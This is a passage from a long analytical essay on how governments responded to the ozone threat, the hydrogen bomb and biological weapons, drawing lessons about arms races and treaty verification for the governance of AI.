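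In 1986 DuPont began supporting an international freeze on emissions, though it still denied that CFCs were an imminent hazard. It and other producers later promised to stop making CFCs. Sunstein considers the reasons unclear. DuPont had apparently made good progress on safe substitutes, and CFCs were not especially profitable. It probably also expected to sell substitutes more successfully than its foreign rivals. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed them in secret.

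The aerosol ban probably helped to bring this about. It had shrunk the American market for CFCs, so companies had less to lose from a treaty and more reason to look for substitutes, which made the treaty cheaper.

### Reagan backs the cautious advisers

Serious negotiations began in December 1986, and officials in Washington were soon arguing among themselves. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the State Department and the EPA wanted a freeze on CFCs, an automatic 20 per cent cut, and then a further 30 per cent cut. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led the opposition, with support from the White House budget office and the departments of Commerce and Agriculture. His side reopened the scientific questions late in the negotiations and opposed the second cut. Paul Gigot, a journalist on a White House fellowship, complained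 that the administration might find itself allied with Germany's Green Party.

Hodel also suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, according to TIME's *Environment*. Environmentalists and other officials attacked the idea within hours, and he backed down.

In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical at first, compared the costs and benefits. It put a money value on deaths prevented, using the value of a statistical life, as regulators do. It estimated that the freeze and the first cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths and bring benefits about 100 times the cost. The second cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, and the council thought that worth the money too. Its estimates left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and all damage to anything other than health.

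The council and the EPA both projected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 if ozone loss continued, most of them far in the future. Sunstein notes that officials chose a fairly low discount rate, which suggests some altruism towards later generations of Americans. The choice mattered a lot because at the 7 per cent rate in Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, a death a century away counts for about a thousandth of a death today.

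The treaty's supporters also argued that industry would face controls anyway. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaigning group, had sued the EPA to make it restrict CFCs further under the 1977 law. George Shultz, the secretary of state, warned the attorney general, Edwin Meese, in a June 1987 letter that without a treaty, courts would probably force the EPA to impose cuts on American companies alone. In the letter, which the U.S. Department of State (1987) later released, he also said that a treaty would stimulate research into alternatives. The Senate had also voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and the virtual elimination of the chemicals.

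Reagan met the two sides on 18 June. "Right now I don't have the answers," he wrote in his diary. Six days later he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported, overruling Hodel. The White House chose not to publicise the decision.

Why Reagan made this decision "remains something of a mystery", according to the National Security Archive. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited Shultz's private interventions. The economists' figures must have helped, and conservatives in the administration were weak that month because of congressional hearings on its secret arms sales to Iran. Shultz later suggested that Reagan's skin cancer operation and love of the outdoors might have made the danger more real to him. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA at the time, told TIME that Reagan was especially supportive once it was clear that business backed a treaty and there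 was a market for alternatives.

Reagan's decision shows that a leader who generally disliked regulation could side with the advisers who took a danger seriously. But the decision was fairly easy, because by then his own economists, the largest producer and nearly the whole Senate supported strong controls, or at least a freeze, and refusing a treaty might have left American industry worse off.

### How the treaty works

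Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. They agreed to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels and then cut them to half that level by 1998. They also agreed to freeze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The limits apply both to what a country makes and to what it consumes, which the treaty defines as

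consumption = production + imports − exports

A government can therefore check its own compliance from factory and customs records, without counting spray cans or refrigerators.

The treaty also discourages countries from staying out. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, and the treaty restricts trade in products containing them. Without these rules, a manufacturer could move to a country that had not signed and sell to everyone else. DuPont had warned of this when it called for as many countries as possible to join. Under the rules, each new member made it more costly for the remaining countries to stay out.

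Poorer countries, which had used few CFCs, got ten more years to meet the limits. In 1990 the members also created a fund to help these countries pay for switching to other chemicals. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that rich states could afford this because substitutes made the benefits of ending CFCs so much larger than the costs.

Members can tighten the treaty as evidence accumulates. They can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer members, and the decision binds everyone. To add a new chemical, they must adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A year after the signing, Thomas said that the danger was greater than scientists had thought and called for a total ban within ten years, the Los Angeles Times reported. In 1990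 the members agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

The treaty's latest large change mainly concerns the climate. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 commits countries to cut HFC consumption by 80 per cent by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The fund must now pay for this too, and the treaty's expert panel estimated that it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, only $360 million of it new money, according to allAfrica. The figure for the previous three years was $965 million.

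### Why the same country refused Kyoto

Ten years after Montreal, governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on greenhouse gases for rich countries. The United States refused to ratify it. In 2001 President George W. Bush said the treaty would seriously harm the American economy, and cited a 95–0 Senate vote as evidence of a consensus against it.

Sunstein attributes the difference to what Americans thought they would gain. The expected benefits of the Montreal Protocol to the United States were so large that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if no other country did. Some of the most influential studies of Kyoto suggested that the United States would lose on balance even if every participating country complied. Sunstein claims only that American officials of both parties saw Kyoto as a bad deal. He does not endorse the studies, and he believes a well-designed climate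 treaty would be in the world's interest.

The United States therefore did better by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. The two militaries racing to build AI in James Miller's story do face one, because each does better by hurrying whatever the other does. Since the United States gained from cutting CFCs even alone, a treaty had the easier task of bringing in countries with less to gain and stopping production from moving abroad. The benefit of cutting alone also helps explain why many countries cut their emissions earlier and by more than the treaty required.

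Daniel Magraw, a specialist in environmental law, replied to a later version of the article. According to the editors' summary of Magraw (2011), in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, he thought the comparison played down important differences between the two problems. He also doubted that cost-benefit analysis was reliable, and thought governments might act on climate change for other reasons.

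Britain is another difficulty for Sunstein's account. British people get skin cancer too, yet their government resisted controls on CFCs for years. Sunstein plausibly attributes this to Britain's CFC exports and the chemical industry's influence. If he is right, a government's view of the national interest can depend heavily on which companies it listens to, so what citizens stand to gain will not reliably predict what their government does.

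### Cheating and recovery

Every member state of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals on its original lists. The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Production should have ended everywhere by 2010. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade, apparently because somebody was making it again.

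Scientists found the source in stages. The gap between CFC-11 concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a source in the north. Air reaching an observatory in Hawaii contained extra CFC-11 mixed with other pollutants typical of eastern Asia. In 2019 a second team took frequent measurements in South Korea and Japan, used weather models to work out where the air had come from, and traced roughly half of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, had meanwhile persuaded Chinese foam makers to admit using the chemical. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to around their earlier level.

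CFCs are unusually easy to police because they stay in the air for decades and scientists in other countries can measure them without permission. This gave the treaty a strong form of verification, a way for one party to check that another keeps an agreement, whereas the ban on biological weapons has none. Even so, the illegal production went on for about five years before anybody reported it, and there were too few monitoring stations to account for all of it.

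A United Nations panel assesses the ozone layer every four years. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the next full assessment is due at the end of 2026. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. It found that Antarctic ozone was recovering, but NOAA's summary reports low confidence in the limited evidence of recovery across most of the rest of the world.

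The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade. Scientists blamed an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps cold air over the Antarctic, and said recovery was still on track for the 2070s, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). They estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been the same as in 2000.

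A gap in the treaty could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, according to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because they expected this use to decline and only 0.5 per cent to leak. The study found that the use instead rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes. Members discussed the exemption in November 2025 but postponed a decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

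### How far governments acted unprompted

The danger could be detected only with instruments, but scientists warned of it more than a decade before they found the hole. Congress and the EPA acted on a theory in the 1970s, while several European governments and some of Reagan's cabinet still doubted it after the hole appeared. A panel set up by NASA did not confirm that CFCs were the main cause of the hole until 1988, after the treaty was signed, so governments acted under some uncertainty.

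Countries had a self-interested reason to act, and the United States had a strong one. But politicians faced no special danger themselves, and Shulman and Thornley show that governments often neglect measures whose benefits far exceed their costs. Governments acted on ozone partly because voters cared about it and the main American producer of CFCs stopped resisting. Companies and governments feared losing sales to foreign competitors, but no state thought that making more CFCs would help it win a war.

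The response was eventually sufficient, though the 1987 treaty was too weak by itself. The EPA has estimated that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2100. But the delay did lasting damage, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere so long that a hole will probably open over the Antarctic every spring for decades.

Dedicated effort seems to have mattered a good deal. The United States and Western Europe had access to the same science in the 1970s. Americans turned against spray cans in large numbers and their government banned most CFC propellants, while in most European countries the public was fairly indifferent and the government avoided binding limits. That fits the view that public pressure led to the American ban, although Europe's larger interest in exports could explain part of the difference in policy. Pressure from outside government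 also produced the lawsuit that made a treaty attractive to American industry. But much of the decisive work in 1987 came from people doing ordinary government jobs, including Shultz, Thomas, Benedick and the White House economists.

Without Rowland and Molina, British scientists would probably still have found the ozone hole in 1985, because they had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1957. Governments might then have acted on the discovery, but they would have started without a decade of research on the cause and without the American law of 1977, and companies would have had less reason to look for substitutes. A treaty would probably still have come, but some years later and after much more damage.

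## The hydrogen bomb: advisers overruled in a race

Nuclear weapons are a harder case than CFCs or asteroids, because a state that gives them up could be at the mercy of one that keeps them. The United States faced this problem twice in the first five years after Hiroshima. In 1946 it offered to give up the atomic bomb, on conditions that the Soviet Union refused. In January 1950 President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, although his senior scientific advisers had urged him not to.

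### The first attempt at control

Scientists warned of a nuclear arms race before the first atomic bomb was tested. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the danger with Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test, seven scientists at the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a secret paper. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that a race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the weapon. The scientists argued that secrecy would not prevent it, because physicists everywhere knew the basic science. They thought other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the report.

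The Franck Report advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning, since a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. It also suggested two ways to enforce such an agreement. Agents of an international board could live at the uranium mines and make sure no country got enough ore to build bombs, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, countries could mine freely while the board tracked every pound of uranium. Under either system, obstructing the board would be treated as ending the agreement.

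The US government dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945, but it quickly took up the idea of international control. By January 1946 the United Nations had set up a commission on atomic energy. In Washington, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, worked out what the United States should propose. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led its consultants.

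*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 rejected a ban that relied on inspectors alone. Much of the work on uranium was nearly the same for peaceful and military purposes, so a country that had promised not to build bombs could legally do most of what building them required. Inspectors could hardly look for a process if they didn't know its principle. A single uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and perhaps students. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a dreary job.

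They proposed instead that an international authority do all the dangerous work itself, including mining uranium, making bomb material and researching explosives. Countries could do the safer work under licence. Inspection would be much easier, because a uranium separation plant run by anyone else would be a violation in itself. The plan set no punishments for violations.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, who had advised two earlier presidents, to present the American proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the international authority and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the authority's plants. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Baruch argued that a state which seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left too little time for debate. The United States would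 stop making bombs and dispose of its own only after the system was working. Time's *Faces to the Sun* described warm approval in the hall, though delegates complained in private that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

The Soviet Union countered five days later with a proposal to ban the weapons first. The order mattered because Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs. The United States, under the Soviet plan, would have disarmed before anyone could check that other countries had not secretly built their own.

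*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes documents from Stalin's papers that show his government adjusting its position without giving up much. In October 1946 a Soviet physicist warned that his country looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent international control within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

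The United States was also cautious because it was sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it would not give up the bomb without adequate controls, according to a government history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office. On 31 December 1946 ten members of the United Nations commission voted for Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless.

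Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure to agree on international control "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two states mistrusted each other, their interests conflicted around the world, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that radical schemes can win support from hard-headed officials when a technology is frightening enough, though the support may be cynical or brief. Leaders responded to a visible danger within months. They proposed handing mines and factories to an international body, which would have seemed absurd a year earlier, but they couldn't reach an agreement.

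### Four months of argument

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Experts had predicted a Soviet bomb around 1952, according to American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago*. But Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that at the end of the war most atomic scientists had estimated that the Soviets would need four or five years. Many officials, he wrote, had forgotten this estimate or never known it. The test shocked Washington, and officials looked for a response.

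The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear programme, and one of its five members, Lewis Strauss, proposed a "superbomb". Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, said he believed his memorandum to the other members had started the debate. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. The superbomb, later called the hydrogen bomb, would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its atoms fused. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a larger explosion, so the only natural limit on the bomb's power is the difficulty of carrying it.

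Physicists had worked on the theory of the hydrogen bomb for seven years without practical results. Edward Teller, the bomb's main champion, now pressed for a crash programme, along with Strauss, several Berkeley scientists and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Truman apparently first heard of the weapon in early October and soon complained of "being blitzed", according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

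On 29 and 30 October the Commission's scientific advisers met under Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine attended, and the General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that all eight opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They did not object to nuclear weapons in general, since the same report asked for more bomb material, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and work on "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient. They also thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years.

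Their military objection partly concerned how explosions scale. The weapon would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an existing bomb but devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. Blast spreads upwards as well as outwards, so the area destroyed grows roughly as

area ∝ energy^(2/3)

and a thousandfold increase in energy gives a hundredfold increase in area. The committee could not tell whether the new bomb would destroy more per dollar than the old one. It would be useful mainly for devastating hundreds of square miles at once, and a target of that size would contain a great many civilians.

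Six members, including Oppenheimer, therefore wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. They doubted that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade. If it did build and use one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also argued that building the weapon would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that refusing to build it might set an example.

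The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite all nations to join a pledge not to develop it. Their proposal avoided much of the trouble over inspection that had sunk the earlier plans, because states could watch for cheating from a distance. Nobody could be sure that a design worked without exploding one, and other countries would very probably detect preparations that led to a test. A state could still do years of secret work before its first test, and Fermi and Rabi relied on the American stock of atomic bombs to guard against that.

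Hardly anyone outside government could take part in this argument. Truman insisted that officials keep even the existence of the question secret, according to The New York Review of Books. A senator mentioned the weapon on television on 1 November, but no newspaper story followed for nearly three weeks.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission sent Truman its views on 9 November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Three of the five members, including Lilienthal, now its chairman, recommended against developing the weapon at that time. Lilienthal thought it would add little to American strength and would deepen the country's mistaken faith in bombs as a cheap defence. Henry Smyth, a physicist, pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

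Strauss and Gordon Dean disagreed. They wanted to approach the Soviet government in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean feared that a public promise of restraint would give the Soviet Union a monopoly. He thought Soviet leaders might put off a war if they knew a single American bomb could obliterate Moscow.

All five accepted a list of technical premises, including that the Soviet Union knew the relevant ideas and could probably build a hydrogen bomb in about the time the United States would need. That premise probably hurt the majority's case more than anything Strauss wrote.

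Truman gave the question to a committee of three: Lilienthal, Acheson, now secretary of state, and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence. While they considered it, McMahon, in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*, called the decision one of the gravest ever to face an American president. He argued that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, but that the United States had a chance of saving itself if it got there first. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb and the United States not to. They considered it imperative to find out whether the weapon would work. The scientific advisers met again on 2 and 3 December, and Oppenheimer reported that none wanted to change their views.

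On 31 January 1950 Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal took their recommendation to the White House. All three had signed it, though Lilienthal still had strong reservations. The meeting reportedly lasted about seven minutes. By the usual account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, his visitors agreed that they could, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

Truman wrote to Lilienthal the same day, telling the Commission to determine whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible and to set the scale and pace of the work jointly with the Defense Department (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950). He also announced the decision publicly. In a second order that day, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), he called for a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet Union's probable atomic bombs and possible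 hydrogen bombs.

### Whether Truman ignored his advisers

Truman's advisers were divided over the hydrogen bomb, so he would have overruled some of them whatever he decided. He overruled the scientists who knew most about the weapon and three of the five commissioners responsible for building it. The military chiefs, the secretaries of state and defence, and the senator in charge of atomic energy all wanted to proceed.

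The two sides mostly agreed about the size of the explosion and the chance that the bomb would work, but they disagreed about how badly it would harm the United States to come second. The scientists thought a Soviet lead in hydrogen bombs would be tolerable because atomic bombs would deter an attack anyway. The Joint Chiefs thought such a lead would be intolerable. Truman's reported question presupposes the military view, since the answer settles the matter only if a Soviet monopoly would be unbearable.

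Truman also passed over a middle course. Dean and Strauss had wanted to approach Moscow privately first, and Fermi and Rabi had suggested a conditional pledge. Either would have tested Soviet intentions but caused some delay. After the failure of Baruch's plan, Truman had little reason to expect success, and even Dean thought the prospects were poor.

### Would restraint have been safe?

York used the record of later tests to estimate what the United States would have lost by showing restraint. The United States exploded its first true hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952. It yielded 10 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the first atomic bombs. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion but yielded only a few hundred kilotons, probably less than the 500 kilotons of the largest American fission bomb. The Soviet Union first tested a true hydrogen bomb in November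 1955.

York then imagined that the United States had held back in 1950 while the Soviet Union had not. In the version he thought most likely, Soviet scientists would have needed until 1957 or 1958 to develop a better design than the one they tested in 1953, because they would have had no American explosion to prove that one existed and no fallout to analyse. The United States would have detected the 1953 test, started a crash programme, and developed the better design first.

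In York's worst plausible scenario, the Soviet Union still tested a hydrogen bomb successfully in November 1955. He estimated that an American programme begun in 1953 would have produced a comparable test between September 1955 and April 1956, helped by faster computers and the results of work on boosting. A lag of a few months would hardly have mattered, because a country needs several years to turn a successful test into a large arsenal. Meanwhile, the United States would still have had its atomic bombs, including the 500-kiloton one.

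Restraint might have delayed the hydrogen bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. York considered them more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, and thought they might have been able to stop the weapon altogether. He thought this was much less likely than not, but that the benefit would have been great enough to justify a small risk.

York reported that both countries had studied the weapon seriously for years and started high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. Andrei Sakharov, who joined the Soviet effort in 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on. This is strong evidence against the hope that the United States could have led by example. It weakens York's argument much less, because he already assumed that the Soviet Union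 would not have stopped.

York's case has other weaknesses. He wrote with 25 years of hindsight, whereas in January 1950 nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb or how long Soviet physicists would take to find out. The alternative history he considered most likely depends on how much those physicists learned from the American test, which he could only guess. And in both of his alternative histories, each country has the bomb by about 1958. If he was right, restraint would have done little harm, but it would probably have delayed hydrogen bombs by only a few years.

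### Agreements after the Cuban missile crisis

The two countries reached their first important agreements on nuclear weapons only after they had nearly gone to war. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks leaders on both sides feared a nuclear war. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. In August, seventeen years after Baruch's speech and more than ten after the first hydrogen bomb, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

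The missile crisis helped bring about the treaty by giving both leaders a reason to finish negotiations that had begun in 1958. Both countries had already stopped testing for nearly three years before the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The treaty exempted underground tests because the two sides still could not agree on how many inspections to allow. It banned the tests that countries could detect from abroad, much as Fermi and Rabi had envisaged, and the superpowers went on testing underground for decades.

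The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. It allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons while they negotiated towards disarmament, and the other members promised not to acquire any and to accept international inspection. In 1963 Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the first limits on their long-range missiles in 1972, but the world's stock of warheads still grew to about 70,000 by the mid-1980s. It has since fallen to around 12,000.

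Part of that system ended on 5 February 2026, when New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired without a successor. The treaty had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections had stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

### Why belief in the danger was not enough

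The danger of nuclear weapons was obvious. Scientists had described the arms race before it began, and the destruction of two cities had shown what a bomb much smaller than the hydrogen bomb could do. Those in charge believed the danger was real. Baruch told the United Nations that the choice was between world peace and world destruction, and even the senator who most wanted the hydrogen bomb wrote of catastrophe. The disagreement in 1949 was over whether the weapon itself was a worse danger than a rival having it alone.

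Leaders also had a personal reason to avoid nuclear war, since Washington and Moscow were obvious targets. But they could hope that owning the bomb would make them safer without their having to use it, whereas leaders have nothing to gain from an asteroid. Anna Salamon's remark that nobody profits if an AI kills everyone assumes that leaders see AI as something like an asteroid. A government that expects to keep its AI under control would see it as something like the bomb, and self-interest could then lead it to take the risk.

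Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union was decisive. Each preferred, or at least said it preferred, a world with no bombs to one in which both had them, but neither would risk being the only one without them. Zaidi and Dafoe note some reasons why AI could be harder to control. Private companies develop most of it, and countries can detect a nuclear explosion more easily than an advance in software. The military value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops helping. But they thought the great powers of 2021 were less completely opposed to each other than those of 1946.

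Governments responded late, and their response was only partly sufficient. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because of treaties and partly because of fear and luck. But governments did not prevent the race, and they had almost no agreements to restrain it during its most dangerous years.

In 1945, scientists who had built the atomic bomb organised to argue for international control and got it onto the agenda. Governments might have raised the subject anyway, but probably with less detailed plans. By 1949, though, people were lobbying both for and against the hydrogen bomb. The Commission's memorandum to Truman described some scientists as "missionaries" for it, and secrecy kept out the public campaigners who might have opposed them. Such campaigners had more influence after 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese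 fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of them. Scientists and peace groups then campaigned against testing for years, so by the time of the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev were already under pressure to sign a test ban.

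## Biological weapons: a ban that one side broke

Truman would not risk being without a weapon that the Soviet Union might have in 1950, but in November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons entirely and asked for nothing in return. These weapons spread germs, such as anthrax bacteria, or toxins, which are poisons that living things make. In 1972 the superpowers and dozens of other countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

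### Nixon's review

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, mostly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. By the late 1960s the work was attracting criticism. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas. The journalist Seymour Hersh published a book that year on the chemical and biological programmes. Other governments objected to the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

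Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, recommended a review in April 1969, partly because he expected more criticism, according to the National Security Archive. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, also thought one was needed. Officials began the study on 28 May and submitted it on 10 November, and Nixon announced his decision on 25 November.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been arguing against biological weapons for years. On a visit to Fort Detrick in 1963, he heard that they could serve the same purpose as nuclear weapons for much less money. He thought the United States should leave them alone for that very reason. It could already destroy any enemy, so a cheap way to kill millions of people would mainly help countries that could not afford nuclear weapons, and they could learn how to do it from American research. He helped organise a petition that about 5,000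 scientists signed. He also knew Kissinger from Harvard and sent him advice during the review. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a thirteen-page paper that he circulated privately that September on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States had signed the protocol but never ratified it.

A panel of the president's science advisers also recommended giving up biological weapons. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they cannot stop an advancing army. Wind and sunlight affect how far they spread, and an epidemic could reach the attacker's own troops. Laird's staff saw little military use for the weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were more reluctant and wanted to keep at least some offensive research.

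However, Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work on the weapons was producing results. Tests at sea in the 1960s had suggested that germs released from an aircraft could infect animals many miles downwind. Nixon more likely ended the programme because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained very little from a second way to kill a city's population. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anybody used germs against the United States, it would answer with nuclear weapons.

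Oppenheimer's committee had made a similar argument against the hydrogen bomb and lost, but few people in Washington thought a Soviet lead in anthrax would be intolerable.

Nixon also kept almost everything his armed forces wanted. His order, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, separated chemical weapons from biological ones. The United States would keep chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. The limits on their use did not cover tear gas or herbicides, so the war in Vietnam could continue as before. Research on defence against germs also continued. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and the government destroyed its stockpile over about three years. No private industry lost a market, whereas the makers of CFCs later did.

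### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon also backed a British proposal for a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire:

- germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes;
- weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes.

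They also had to destroy any such weapons they had or convert them to peaceful use, and they may not help anyone else get them. Whether germs such as anthrax bacteria are legal to hold depends on what their owner means to do with them, because doctors and vaccine makers need the same germs that a weapons designer would use.

The treaty has no system of verification, with no inspectorate and no requirement that members declare their laboratories. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia has one now. Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors since the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, and the United States did not insist on them in 1972. It had already given up its own biological weapons, so signing required no further concession.

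### Biopreparat

In the early 1970s, the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons and that their country was falling behind in the field. Within about two years of signing the convention, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Its hidden purpose was to develop biological weapons and be ready to produce them in quantity.

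Most of what outsiders know about Biopreparat's size comes from Ken Alibek, its first deputy director. By his account, it employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites, and the whole Soviet programme, including military laboratories, employed about 60,000. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. Smallpox became more attractive as a weapon after the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, because countries stopped vaccinating. Some of Alibek's claims, especially about viruses that combined two diseases, remain unconfirmed, but other evidence supports the broad outline of his account.

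An accident nearly exposed the programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a large city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and Meselson himself found the Soviet explanation plausible for some years.

He changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992. The team worked out where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Farther along the same line, sheep and cows had died up to 50 kilometres away. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores might have caused the outbreak.

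By then people from inside the programme had begun to talk. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a far larger effort than Western intelligence agencies had suspected. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992, and that year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the programme had existed, said military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths, and ordered an end to offensive research. Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit suspect sites but never opened its main military laboratories, and later Russian officials again denied that the country had broken the treaty.

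### Why a state might sign and cheat

Suppose a secret weapons programme is worth *g* to a government, exposure would cost it *c*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. On self-interest alone, cheating pays if

*g* > *p* × *c*

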